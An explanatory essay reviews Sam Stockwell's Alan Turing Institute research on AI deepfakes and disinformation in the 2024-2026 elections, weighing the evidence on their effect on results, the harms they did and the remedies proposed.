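# Sam Stockwell's research on AI, elections and disinformation at the Alan Turing Institute

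## Sam Stockwell, CETaS and the May 2024 report on the UK general election

Sam Stockwell studies how people use artificial intelligence to mislead the public, especially around elections. He is a researcher in London at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), the Alan Turing Institute's policy research centre on technology and national security. In 2024 he was lead author of three CETaS reports on AI and elections. He and his colleagues found no conclusive evidence that AI fakes had changed a national result that year, but they did find that the fakes had harmed candidates and people's trust in what they see online.

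Stockwell came to the subject from counter-terrorism. Encompass' *Sam Stockwell*, an early author profile, lists him as a research assistant at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, where he worked on defence, security and infrastructure. Before that he studied the effect of the coronavirus on extremist content online for the Henry Jackson Society, a security think tank. King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*, the notice for a panel on his election work, shows that by 2024 he was a research associate at CETaS with a stated interest in countering radicalisation and violent extremism. By February 2026 he was a senior research associate. His background shows in the election reports, which assess fake videos much as a security analyst would assess any other threat, by considering who is behind them and when they are likely to appear.

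The Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, launched CETaS in June 2022 to inform British security policy. According to techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022), it released an analysis of disinformation in Russia's war on Ukraine at the launch. Some of the centre's readers also commission its work. The UK Government, which describes CETaS as independent, has announced a CETaS report on AI in national security decisions that the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ jointly commissioned. A centre with such clients has good reason to look hard for threats, so a finding of little effect is somewhat more persuasive from CETaS than from, say, a social media company.

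Generative AI means AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. People doctored photographs long before such systems existed, but fakes are now easier for anyone to make and spread faster, according to the UK Government's *Online disinformation and AI threat guidance for electoral candidates and officials*. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video of a person doing or saying something that never happened. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive, while misinformation is spread without that intent.

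An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift the opinions or behaviour of a public, often while hiding who is behind it. Some specialist definitions, such as the one in *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, require at least some covert activity. Stockwell's 2024 reports use the term in their titles but also cover much that was neither organised nor covert. After the vote, he wrote in The Strategist's *AI disinformation* that members of the public had made most of the viral misleading AI content in the UK campaign, and that many of them said they were joking or trolling.

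The main publications, in order, are:

- May 2024: *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: The Threat to the UK General Election*
- September 2024: *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Threat Analysis of the 2024 UK and European Elections*
- November 2024: *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Safeguarding Future Elections*
- November 2025: *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots: AI and Election Security in 2025*
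- February 2026: a report on AI information threats in public crises

Stockwell has also written with Rosamund Powell on age assurance, the methods websites use to check how old their users are.

### Why people feared deepfakes in 2024

More than 60 countries voted in 2024, and many officials expected AI to do serious damage. In January, a World Economic Forum report ranked AI-generated false content second among the risks most likely to set off a global crisis that year. In February, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb". The Munich Security Conference (2024) included both predictions in an October review of how accurate they had been. *Don't Panic Yet*, a sceptical paper on generative AI and elections, quotes a 2023 prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

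Some of the alarm was based on real cases. In October 2023, on the eve of the Labour Party conference, a synthetic audio clip of Keir Starmer abusing his staff circulated online. PoliticsHome reported that the intonation was a little off and that the accounts sharing the clip were clearly doing so for fun, but some listeners believed it, and the Conservative MP Simon Clarke called the technology "a new threat to democracy". Some of the fake Starmer clips drew 1.5 million views, and Labour complained that X would not take them down. In January 2024, up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary.

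Lancaster University's *How to protect UK general elections from AI generated disinformation* summarises the practical concerns of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre: the new techniques are cheaper, make it easier to target millions of voters and carry a lower risk of detection. These concerns don't establish whether a fake changes anyone's vote, but by the spring of 2024 enough elections had taken place to investigate that question.

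### The May 2024 briefing paper

CETaS published its first election paper on 29 May 2024, days after Rishi Sunak called a general election for 4 July. Stockwell wrote it with Megan Hughes, Phil Swatton and Katie Bishop. Hughes, also at CETaS, had led projects on disinformation and conspiracy theories at RAND Europe, and Swatton was a data scientist in the Turing Institute's applied defence and security team. According to *AI's Growing Hand in Modern Elections* (2024), a summary on the personal blog That Tech Dive, the work began well before Sunak's announcement and drew on case studies, existing literature and advice from specialists in AI, cybersecurity and political science.

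The report centred on a desk survey, in which the team drew on what others had already reported and ran no experiment on voters. On the day of publication, Horton (2024) reported in *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* that 19 of 112 national elections "taking place since January 2023 or forthcoming in 2024" showed examples of AI-enabled interference.

The authors then compared results with polling to see whether AI had kept any candidate from an expected win. If a fake had swung a race, the candidate it targeted should have done markedly worse than the polls implied. They found no "clear signs of significant changes in election results" relative to the polls (quoted in GovTech's *Is the Impact of AI on the Election Being Overblown?*).

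The rest of the paper looked ahead to the July election and, as TechInformed reports, divided the threats into three kinds. Campaign threats aim to change how voters behave or what they think of a candidate or issue. Information threats degrade the quality of information in general, which confuses voters and makes the result less credible. Infrastructure threats target the people and systems that run the election, for instance through AI-written phishing emails to election officials or "hack and leak" operations, in which intruders steal private material and publish it.

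They also used evidence from recent elections and academic studies to place the threats on a timeline, and estimated when the authorities would still have time to intervene. In the months, weeks and hours before polling, they thought AI would likely be used to smear candidates, falsely claim that a candidate had withdrawn, shape attitudes on a particular issue and produce deceptive adverts. During the polling period, they expected deepfakes and fake news articles that would confuse people about how, where and when to vote. After the polls closed, they expected false declarations of victory before the votes were counted, then deepfakes and bot accounts (social media accounts run by software that poses as a person) alleging fraud.

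The available remedies depend on when disinformation appears. A campaign has weeks to rebut a smear that appears in early June, but only a few hours to correct a false report on polling morning that a candidate has dropped out. British broadcasters also stop discussing election issues while the polls are open, so a correction may have trouble getting on air.

To address that problem, the paper recommended that Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Electoral Commission, which oversees elections, work with the press regulator IPSO on guidance for reporting content that is or may be AI-generated, particularly around polling day. It also recommended that Ofcom and the Electoral Commission write guidelines on AI in campaigning and seek voluntary agreements from the parties, with AI-generated election material clearly marked. The Electoral Commission was also asked to include advice on AI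 threats in its voter information, including attempts to mislead people about when and where to vote.

The May 2024 report recommended that two government bodies, the Defending Democracy Taskforce and the Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit, rehearse deepfake and voter-suppression scenarios with local election officials, news outlets and social media companies. It also recommended that the Taskforce keep a live repository of AI material from recent and upcoming elections so that analysts could follow trends.

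The requests arose from a concern that electoral law was ambiguous on AI. The report argued that somebody could use a system like ChatGPT to fabricate an endorsement without clearly breaking a rule. Accounts of the report differ on whether the ambiguity was already leading to misuse. Horton writes that it "could lead to" misuse, while TechInformed quotes a line saying that it was "currently resulting in misuse".

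### What 19 in 112 means

The 112 elections included some that had not yet happened, so the 19 with AI interference, or 17 per cent, do not show that it affected about one in six of the elections held. Other accounts soon left out this qualification. TechInformed wrote of "112 national elections since January 2023", and the GovTech essay wrote of more than 100 elections held since 2023.

The difference could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the 112 elections still lay ahead in May 2024 and that none of those had yet attracted any AI interference. The share among completed elections would then be 19 in 72, or 26 per cent. The second assumption is doubtful, because fakes can appear long before polling day, as the Starmer clip did nine months before the UK vote. If some of the 19 were elections still to come, they would have to be removed from the numerator as well. Nobody can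 work out the true rate without knowing which elections had already taken place, so it is safest to treat the figure as a count. By May 2024 the team knew of 19 national elections with some AI interference.

That count is probably too low. A survey of public reports includes only what journalists, fact-checkers and platforms have noticed and written up. It will tend to miss fakes shared in private messages and machine-written text that readers take for a person's. Researchers at the Brookings Institution spent several months trying to build a database of AI in political communications and found just 71 examples, in part because platforms disclose so little. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working*, they call the task nearly impossible and reject confident claims in both directions, including the claim that 2024 was the AI election that never happened.

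The count also depends on definitions. An election is included whether it saw one crude audio clip or a sustained foreign campaign. Interference is also a much narrower category than use. The Munich Security Conference found that campaigns in Pakistan, Indonesia and India used generative AI freely, for instance to have candidates address voters in languages they did not speak, and mostly without trying to deceive anyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* covers every case that the magazine WIRED had collected from 2024 and classes half of them as not deceptive. The IPIE (2025), an international scientific panel on the information environment, later built its own database from global media and reported that generative AI was widely used in the 2024 elections. Much of the difference between that finding and the CETaS figure of 19 in 112 may be because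 the IPIE counted campaign use across the whole year, while the CETaS team counted interference up to May.

I think the weaknesses in the comparison with polls matter more than the denominator, because the paper's main conclusion rests on that comparison. Polls routinely miss by a few points, so a fake that moved one per cent of voters would be indistinguishable from ordinary error. A smear that worked months before the vote would already have lowered the candidate's polling, so the final result would still match expectations. Even when a result is a surprise, the cause can be unclear. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording appeared to catch the leader of Progressive Slovakia discussing how to rig the vote. The party then suffered what the Munich Security Conference calls an upset loss, but it remains uncertain how much the recording contributed. This may be why Horton describes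 the researchers as finding "limited evidence" that AI had deprived a candidate of an expected win, which is a slightly weaker claim than finding none.

So the test could have detected a large, late swing but very little else. Other research makes such a swing unlikely. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections was zero. In another study, an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters produced only small differences in turnout. If well-funded professional campaigns move so few people, a handful of fake clips would have to be far more persuasive to overturn a national result. This evidence supports the paper's conclusion at least as much as the polling comparison does.

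### A limited effect and an urgent warning

The press coverage of 29 May led with the claim that time was running out for regulators. Stockwell and Alexander Babuta, the director of CETaS, published *Ticking Time Bomb* (Stockwell and Babuta, 2024) in a security magazine. The article reports no clear evidence that AI had changed an election result anywhere, so a reader might fairly ask why anyone should hurry.

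The finding and the warning are compatible partly because the finding was about who won past elections, while the warning was about damage that leaves the winner unchanged, such as confusion over what is real and abuse of candidates. The warning was also about a UK campaign in which the parties had no agreed rules. Babuta said "We shouldn't overplay the idea that our elections are no longer secure", but argued that this was the moment to prepare. Stockwell made the narrower point that, with the campaign already under way, there was "no clear guidance" on using AI to create misleading electoral material. Both positions are consistent with the survey. Guidelines and voluntary agreements also require few resources, so they make sense as precautions even against a harm that has so far been rare.

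The tone is harder to defend. According to TechInformed, Stockwell and his co-authors observed that mainstream media amplified the few examples of misuse and so inflated public anxiety. The GovTech essay, which relies on the CETaS figures, goes further and argues that alarm about AI can itself feed distrust of news and institutions. A headline about a ticking time bomb adds to that alarm, even if a magazine editor chose the words. The timeline can also mislead, because readers can easily mistake a possible threat for a probable one when it has a date attached.

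The requests were also hard to meet because regulators had 36 days between publication and polling to draft guidance, consult the press and get rival parties to agree, all during a campaign. Stockwell then monitored that campaign, and his September paper identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes, as Europarabct reported.

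## What the 2024 studies found about deepfakes and election results

The 16 British cases come from a study that CETaS carried out in June and July 2024, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Stockwell covered the UK general election, the European Parliament election and the French parliamentary election, and counted viral cases, meaning pieces or campaigns of misleading AI content that spread widely online. There were 11 in the EU and French elections combined, for a total of 27.

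Stockwell outlined the method in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, which he prepared for a parliamentary committee in January 2025. The centre monitored published material on how people were using AI during the UK campaign, and journalists at the BBC, Channel 4 News and Australia's ABC News reported many of the incidents he cites. The September count therefore leaves out any fake that nobody reported, as does the May survey of 112 elections. The count also depends on how many views make something viral, and Carter gives the totals in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* without stating a threshold.

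Other researchers reached different conclusions about the same elections, partly because they counted different things. DGAP's *France*, an analysis based on 482 news articles, calls AI "a significant force" in the two French votes of 2024, but it covers parody and voter profiling as well as interference. A University of Texas at Austin team studied all three elections and reached a conclusion closer to Stockwell's. Deepfakes of Olaf Scholz, Keir Starmer and Marine Le Pen had circulated, some of them satirical, but the team did not yet consider deepfakes a dominant factor, according to ANSA's *EP poll not deepfake armageddon some media predicted* (2024).

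### Amateurs, bots and CopyCop

Members of the public made most of the UK's viral fakes, typically clips in which a candidate appeared to say something controversial. Stockwell and his colleagues suggested in The Strategist that those who weren't joking may have wanted to help their party or been fed up with conventional campaigning.

Foreign states were active too, but mostly with older methods that don't require generative AI. The bot accounts that investigators found during the campaign circulated some AI-generated material, but most were astroturfing, which means using many fake accounts to make a position or candidate look more popular than it is. These accounts posted thousands of fake comments under relevant posts, and some had possible links to Russia. The campaign group Global Witness found that automated accounts on X had spread divisive falsehoods about climate change and migration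 in posts viewed 150 million times, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities must lend their weight to combating AI disinformation*.

The operators of the CopyCop network, who had strong connections to a Russian-affiliated disinformation network called Doppelganger, wanted to confuse the British public about the war in Ukraine and reduce support for military aid. They pasted real news stories into AI chatbots and had the chatbots rewrite them to suit that aim. This gave them a supply of plausible articles at almost no cost. But they often left their instructions to the chatbot in the published text, and most of these articles attracted little engagement.

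Some of the material reached tens of thousands of users after Russian media influencers shared it. The influencers often hid an article's source so that readers would assume a credible outlet had published it, a tactic known as information laundering. AI had made the articles easy to produce, but the operators still needed influencers to get them read.

### The US election and three tracked deepfakes

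The November 2024 report, which Stockwell wrote with Hughes, Swatton, Zhang, Hall and Kieran, also covered the US presidential election. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the team as finding "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation than in elections earlier that year.

Smears were the most common type. One video appeared to show Kamala Harris making derogatory comments about Donald Trump, and another fake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the July attempt on Trump's life. American users also seem to have made most of the fabricated celebrity endorsements. One had Taylor Swift backing Trump, and another had Martin Luther King, who died in 1968, doing the same.

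The foreign operations were more varied. Russian-linked bots posted about Ukraine, while Chinese-linked bots amplified conspiracy theories about the assassination attempts. The Chinese-linked accounts also ran polls on campaign issues, which let them collect demographic information about American voters for possible later use. Networks affiliated with Russia and Iran set up fake US news sources, some presented by a hired actor and others by an AI-generated face and voice. In another campaign, someone used AI-enhanced software to create many fake X profiles that could post, then like and repost one another's posts.

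CETaS also commissioned data tracking to see who had spread three of the most prominent deepfakes. One was a parody campaign video that imitated Harris's voice. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent Americans with right-leaning views who had shared misleading content before, and none showed signs of being a bot. The video peaked after Elon Musk, who had publicly backed Trump, reposted it. The original post carried a parody label, but Musk's repost did not. His caption was "This is amazing" with a laughing emoji (Swenson, 2024, *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris*). Within days the original had 14.4 million views and Musk's repost almost 130 million, according to Quartz.

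The fake of the Secret Service agent spread differently. Of the ten most influential accounts that amplified it, at least four clearly identified it as a deepfake. Three of these belonged to US news providers and one to a fact-checking organisation. CETaS found that deepfakes often peaked after mainstream outlets had picked them up and concluded that coverage could spread a fake further. That is plausible, but newsrooms tend to cover things that are already spreading, so a peak after the coverage doesn't prove that the coverage caused it. Total views or shares also combine people who believed a fake with people who first saw it in an article debunking it and may not have been deceived.

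### Why the fakes probably changed little

Stockwell gives three reasons for the lack of effect. AI fakes rarely went viral, made up a small share of the falsehoods in circulation, and often reached people who already agreed with their message. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

The low number of cases is well supported for visible deepfakes. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, built a larger American collection from an incident database, fact-checkers and news alerts. They included deepfakes of political figures whether or not they had gone viral, yet found only 231 for May to December 2024. They found none for most days, and 149 of the 231 date from six days in August, just before the Democratic convention. They discarded 59 of their 414 potential items because these were no longer online,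 so even a careful search after the event misses some of what circulated.

A small number of fakes can still reach many people, though. The Harris parody is one item in any such list, and it had more views than the United States has households. With an audience that large, the low count implies a small effect in the American case only if the fakes had little power to persuade.

Stockwell said in a 2026 interview that "only around 4–5% of disinformation came from AI tools" in the European elections, as quoted in Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*.

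He named no source for the figure, but the closest match is the monthly monitoring by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a fact-checking network. EDMO's *EU-related disinformation keeps growing before the EU Parliament elections* (2024) reports that 59 of the 1,643 fact-checking articles the network's members published in May 2024 dealt with AI-generated content. For June, the month of the vote, EDMO's *Post-election disinformation suggests election rigging in June* (2024) reports 67 of 1,750. Both shares round to 4 per cent, and April's was slightly higher.

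If this is the source, Stockwell's description of it is too broad. EDMO counted articles on every subject, including the war in Gaza, the climate and Covid-19, so its 4 per cent is not a share of election disinformation. It is also not a share of all the false content that people saw, because fact-checkers choose what to check and a fake seen by a thousand people counts the same as one seen by ten million. In the Dutch election of October 2025, for example, AI content was again a small part of the total, but some deepfake posts drew 23 times the engagement of standard political content, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026).

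Still, the low share fits what else EDMO's members saw, since people can claim that an election was rigged without AI-generated content. After the European vote, false stories of fraud spread in several countries, and some simply exploited technical errors in media coverage or in the provisional results.

The claim that audiences already agreed is harder to assess. The tracking data support it for the people who did most to spread the Harris parody. But sharers are a small, committed minority of those who see a post, and 130 million views will have included many people who weren't partisans. Fakes can also affect an election by making people who already agree with them angrier and more likely to vote. CETaS concluded that the fakes had probably consolidated existing beliefs, "including discriminatory views of women", but tracking shares on social media can't show whether that raised turnout.

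*Don't Panic Yet*, the review by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, supports Stockwell's conclusion with a different argument. They argue that the main obstacle is the difficulty of persuading voters. Campaigns struggle to reach the voters they want, tailoring messages with AI has had limited success, and people's social and economic circumstances influence their votes far more than any piece of content. This argument is stronger than a count of viral clips because it would hold even if the count were several times too low. However, the review draws on existing research and does not measure the effect of any particular deepfake in 2024.

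### No evidence of an effect, or evidence of no effect

Summaries of this work often go further than Stockwell does. The IET reported that AI fakes "did not meaningfully impact election results" in the three European contests. In September, Stockwell told Carter that "there remains no evidence AI has impacted the result of an election", and in later evidence to Parliament he referred to "no conclusive evidence". ECCI reported in *AI impacted EU elections* (2024) that there was no conclusive evidence that AI content had manipulated the United States result, but also too little data to tell.

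Counting viral cases in news reports could not reveal even a large shift in votes, because the counts contain no information about how people voted. Finding no shift this way is therefore not evidence that there wasn't one. To measure a fake's effect, researchers would need to know who saw it, which only the platforms can establish with any precision. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) therefore calls for researchers to have better access to platform data. They would also need a comparison group of similar voters who didn't see the fake. This is difficult because, as the Harris case suggests, the people most likely to come across a fake often differ politically from everyone else. A comparison that didn't account for this would mostly measure existing political differences, such as those between Elon Musk's followers and other voters.

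Even with good data, a small effect would be hard to detect. Suppose a fifth of the voters in a constituency see a fake, and one in a hundred of those viewers switches from the targeted candidate to the main rival. Each switch cuts the target's lead by two votes, so the lead shrinks by 2 × 0.20 × 0.01, or 0.4 percentage points. A researcher would need to survey roughly 39,000 viewers and as many non-viewers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the one-point drop in the target's support among viewers at the usual level of statistical significance.

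Such an effect wouldn't change the result of most national elections. Labour won the UK election by a landslide. Trump won Pennsylvania, the largest of the contested states, by about 1.7 points, and on the same assumption about exposure, more than one viewer in 25 would have had to switch votes to account for that margin. Professional campaigns rarely persuade that large a share of people. This comparison of margins with plausible effects, much more than the count of 27 cases, makes it reasonable to believe that deepfakes did not decide the national results of 2024.

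The same 0.4 points could matter more in small contests. In a seat where 40,000 people vote, it amounts to 160 votes, and some seats are closer than that. Stockwell told the parliamentary committee that the risk was higher in local and regional races, where voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching. In the United States, the team had already found AI-generated falsehoods aimed at candidates down to the local level. None of the 2024 studies tests whether such falsehoods changed the result of a local or regional race.

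### The 48 per cent survey

Gilbert + Tobin mention a survey that seems to contradict these findings, in which 48 per cent of US respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. The figure matches one from the security company McAfee (2024), which asked Americans about deepfakes shortly before the election. In McAfee's survey, 63 per cent said they had seen a deepfake in the past 60 days, and the 48 per cent is a share of those people only, or about 30 per cent of everyone asked. The influence could also be slight, since FOX Business' *Nearly 50% of voters said deepfakes had some influence on election decision* (2024) describes it as "some influence". McAfee sells deepfake detection, so it had an interest in a high number.

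A better survey of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter either. People would leave out any deepfake that fooled them, and some would count genuine footage they took for fake. They also don't know how they would have voted if they hadn't seen the deepfakes. And "influence" could be in either direction, so a voter who was disgusted by the Harris parody and became more determined to vote for her could truthfully answer yes.

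### Persuasion by chatbots

Controlled experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning who sees a message. In one such study of about 2,000 people, published in Science in September 2024, talking to a chatbot that offered fact-based counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent on average, according to Poland Insight. Stockwell cites work of this kind as a benefit of AI, but a chatbot this persuasive might also be able to convince people of false claims.

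Postiglione and colleagues cite research in which AI-generated falsehoods seemed credible to audiences and affected their beliefs and attitudes.

These results don't undermine Stockwell's conclusion about 2024. The people in the chatbot study talked with a system that argued with them, whereas someone scrolling past a fake video sees it for a few seconds and may already know which side it favours. Changing someone's beliefs also doesn't necessarily change their vote.

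But they do limit how far the conclusion extends. EDMO attributed the low share of AI content before the European vote to the limitations of the technology at the time, a reason that is now much weaker. More importantly, a count of viral cases would miss private conversations with chatbots, even if those conversations began to shift votes in large numbers.

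## Harm without a changed result, and the proposed remedies

Stockwell thinks AI fakes can damage an election even when they don't change who wins. In his January 2025 evidence to Parliament, he described several such harms, including confusion among voters, abuse of candidates and deepfake pornography of female politicians. These harms are easier to document than a shift in votes, because one victim is enough to show that a fake hurt somebody. But individual cases are much weaker evidence for his broader claims that trust is eroding and that women may become less willing to stand for office.

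### Voters unsure what is real

During the 2024 campaigns, some users said they couldn't tell whether election material online was authentic. Carter reports that others mistook legitimate political content for AI-generated material. People who comment online aren't a representative sample, so we can't tell from their comments how many voters were confused.

In 2024 Ofcom found that 56 per cent of people were concerned about deepfakes' impact on the general election and 46 per cent weren't sure whether they had seen one, according to *Establish stronger rules to deal with political deepfakes*, a briefing by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. In a March 2026 YouGov poll of UK adults for Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026), only 3 per cent said they found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated.

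YouGov also found that four in five respondents were concerned about political misinformation. Of those, 48 per cent said it had affected their trust in political institutions over the past year, 42 per cent their confidence that elections are free and fair, and 27 per cent their likelihood of voting. As shares of all adults, these are roughly 38, 34 and 22 per cent. The numbers are large, but they cover all political misinformation, with or without AI. Respondents also had to judge what had caused their own distrust, which people aren't good at. Full Fact, which paid for the poll, campaigns for tighter rules.

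In September 2024 Stockwell spoke of a "persistent erosion of confidence" in what is real online. That is a claim about change over time, but each of these polls was taken at a single moment. The closest thing to a trend is in exposure to deepfakes. About a quarter of voters reported seeing or hearing one during the 2024 general election (Eichler, 2026). *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) reports that, before the May 2026 local elections, 30 per cent said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a candidate or politician. Differences in question wording could explain a gap that small, and even a real rise in exposure wouldn't show that confidence had fallen.

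The Scottish Election Study's *Fake news, real concern* (2026) found that people who worried about deepfakes also tended to worry about the health of the electoral process, whatever their party or their view of Scotland's constitutional future. So the worry isn't just partisans complaining about the other side. But it's unclear whether worrying about deepfakes made people doubt elections, because those who already had doubts may have been quicker to worry about deepfakes.

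### Abuse, sexual deepfakes and lost labels

Stockwell and his co-authors had already concluded in May 2024 that deepfakes had incited online hate against political figures, according to TechInformed. London mayor Sadiq Khan called for a crackdown on disinformation after a fake recording of him making inflammatory remarks just before Remembrance weekend.

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest harm in the 2024 research. Channel 4 News found such clips of leading British politicians during the general election campaign, and many of the women targeted told reporters they felt distressed or "sick". A video can humiliate the woman in it even if no viewer believes it is real, so fact-checking does little to help her.

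Stockwell suggests that further cases could have a "chilling" effect on women's willingness to stand. He is right to word this as a possibility, because a researcher testing it would have to find women who had considered standing and decided against it, then separate the effect of deepfakes from that of all the other abuse politicians receive. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds shares this fear. In PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of The Next Elections*, she recalls an anti-corruption activist in Montenegro whom politicians discredited with the help of a sexually explicit deepfake. That case makes the concern plausible but doesn't show how many people deepfakes have kept out of politics.

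Parody is harder to classify. In September 2024 Stockwell warned that some voters could mistake realistic satire for fact. The best-known example is the Harris video, which its maker labelled as parody but Elon Musk reposted without the label. A rule requiring only makers to label parody would not have prevented this. Gilbert + Tobin point out that even a labelled parody can leave a misleading impression of a candidate.

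### The harm done by exaggerated fear

When the November 2024 report came out, Alexander Babuta, the director of CETaS, said that malicious content and the fear of interference "can be equally damaging to democracy". Stockwell told Parliament that hyperbole about AI was helping to create an environment in which conspiracy theories could thrive.

He supported this with the case of Mark Matlock, a Reform UK candidate. In July 2024 social media users decided that Matlock did not exist, because his profile picture looked AI-edited. He was a real candidate, and he received online abuse. The November report describes a similar case in America, where some people insisted that footage of President Biden's televised address on his withdrawal from the race was fake, pointing to his supposedly unnatural skin colour.

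Neither case involved a deceptive deepfake, so suspicion alone did the damage. It is unclear whether alarm about AI caused that suspicion. People hostile to Reform UK or to Biden had their own reasons to believe the worst, and claims of faked footage are much older than generative AI. Researchers could test the effect of alarm by showing some people alarming coverage of deepfakes, showing others none, and asking both groups to judge genuine clips. Without such a test, the two cases show that people mistake real things for AI, and the role of the hype is a reasonable guess.

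Fear was widespread. Carter cites a study in which 87.4 per cent of people in the UK were concerned about deepfakes affecting election results, and *Don't Panic Yet* puts concern about AI fakes across eight countries at 84 per cent. Stockwell had found only 27 viral cases in three European elections. But people can sensibly worry about a rare event, and nobody has a common scale for judging whether the fear and the fakes are "equally" damaging.

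Stockwell also describes how AI helped in the same elections, partly to counter the alarm. Full Fact used it to sort politicians' claims by urgency so that staff could check the most pressing first. Over the 2024 campaign, its tools processed 136 million words and its staff produced about 217 verdicts. Climate campaigners released a clearly labelled deepfake of the BBC presenter Fiona Bruce to protest at how little the election debates covered the environment. One candidate ran as "AI Steve", a chatbot that took questions from the public and, with volunteers' help, turned them into policy proposals.

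Stockwell also expects AI to help smaller parties produce cheap adverts tailored to particular groups of voters. This is an odd benefit to list, because anyone running an influence operation wants the same ability.

### The elections of 2025

More than 100 national elections were due in 2025. In *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, Stockwell (2025) examined how misuse of AI had changed as the tools improved. He identified financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. He argued that the conduct of some political parties made the problem worse, as did data poisoning, in which people plant false material where AI systems will collect it so that chatbots repeat it.

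The scams cause a kind of harm that the 2024 reports did not emphasise. Criminals use a politician's face to promote fake investments, and victims lose money regardless of who wins the election.

During Ireland's presidential election that October, a fake video was used to try to reduce turnout. It showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and that the vote was cancelled, and it included a call for her supporters not to vote. Connolly won, but the video may still have kept some of her supporters at home.

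PoliticsHome gives examples involving British parties. The Conservative frontbencher Robert Jenrick shared an obviously AI-generated video of the justice secretary, David Lammy, in a clown costume. A local Reform UK website went offline after critics accused it of presenting AI-generated people as supporters, which would be a more serious deception if true.

Stockwell built the 2025 analysis on data from his three earlier reports. Its abstract describes new forms of misuse but reports no changed election result, so it extends the 2024 conclusion rather than withdrawing it. But it makes 2024 a worse guide to later elections, because he had expected little effect partly due to the low volume of AI fakes, and that volume has probably risen. PoliticsHome cites research by the non-profit Reset Tech on more than 150 YouTube channels that promoted anti-Labour narratives and fabrications about politicians.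 In 2025 the channels produced over 56,000 videos, which drew almost 1.2 billion views, or about 21,000 per video. Most of those videos wouldn't be considered viral, so a count of viral cases like Stockwell's would leave them out.

Stockwell ended the analysis by proposing measures to protect the 2026 elections. The best evidence on how those elections went in Britain comes from the Electoral Commission's deepfake detection pilot, which ran during the May elections. Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that an AI system analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten to be "really quite misleading" and referred them to the platforms or the police. The Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said the posts hadn't had a "giant effect".

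The count of ten posts can be reconciled with the 30 per cent of voters who said they had seen a deepfake or other AI item. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026) describes the source of the 30 per cent figure, an online survey of 2,005 adults in the week before the vote. The survey question would have included harmless jokes, while the Commission's reviewers were looking for misleading material. One popular clip can also reach many people, and some respondents will have mistaken real footage for AI. The pilot could count only what its software caught. Both findings fit Stockwell's picture of 2024, in which AI content was familiar to voters and seriously deceptive cases were few.

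### The four-part plan

The November 2024 report contains CETaS's fullest set of remedies. Stockwell and his co-authors arranged them by the stages of disinformation: its creation, its spread, people's engagement with it, and society's response to it.

The first aim was to make disinformation harder or riskier to produce. The team wanted the government to review defamation, privacy and electoral law, and to embed provenance records in its own digital content. These records show who made a file and how it was edited.

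Stockwell also asked the government to amend section 54 of the *Elections Act 2022* so that any digitally edited campaign advert would have to contain a record of how it was edited and by whom. He meant this to cover basic editing software as well as generative AI. Section 41 of the Act requires certain online campaign material to carry an imprint, a short statement identifying who is behind it, but a party can meet that duty without disclosing that it has altered the pictures.

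Campaigners have complied poorly with the existing imprint rules. In the 2024 general election, 68.9 per cent of the material that needed an imprint had one of some kind, but only 5.7 per cent met every requirement, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026). The amendment would also have missed most of the fakes in Stockwell's UK study, because members of the public, not parties, made them. It would mainly deal with misuse by parties, which became a larger concern for him in 2025.

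To limit the spread of disinformation, CETaS proposed government-coordinated benchmarks for deepfake detectors, an Ofcom code of conduct on disinformation and fuller Electoral Commission guidance for parties that use AI. It accepted that detection would never stop everything, and thought that cutting off bot account owners' income might be more effective than pursuing the accounts one by one.

The measures to counteract engagement concern how people come across a fake. The team recommended that the press regulator IPSO revise its guidance on reporting major incidents, for instance by advising newsrooms not to link to the harmful content. This follows from the finding that deepfakes often peaked after mainstream coverage. The team also recommended a committee of senior officials, modelled on a Canadian protocol, to warn the public about serious disinformation during a campaign. The researchers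 set a high threshold for these warnings because an official announcement could interfere with the election.

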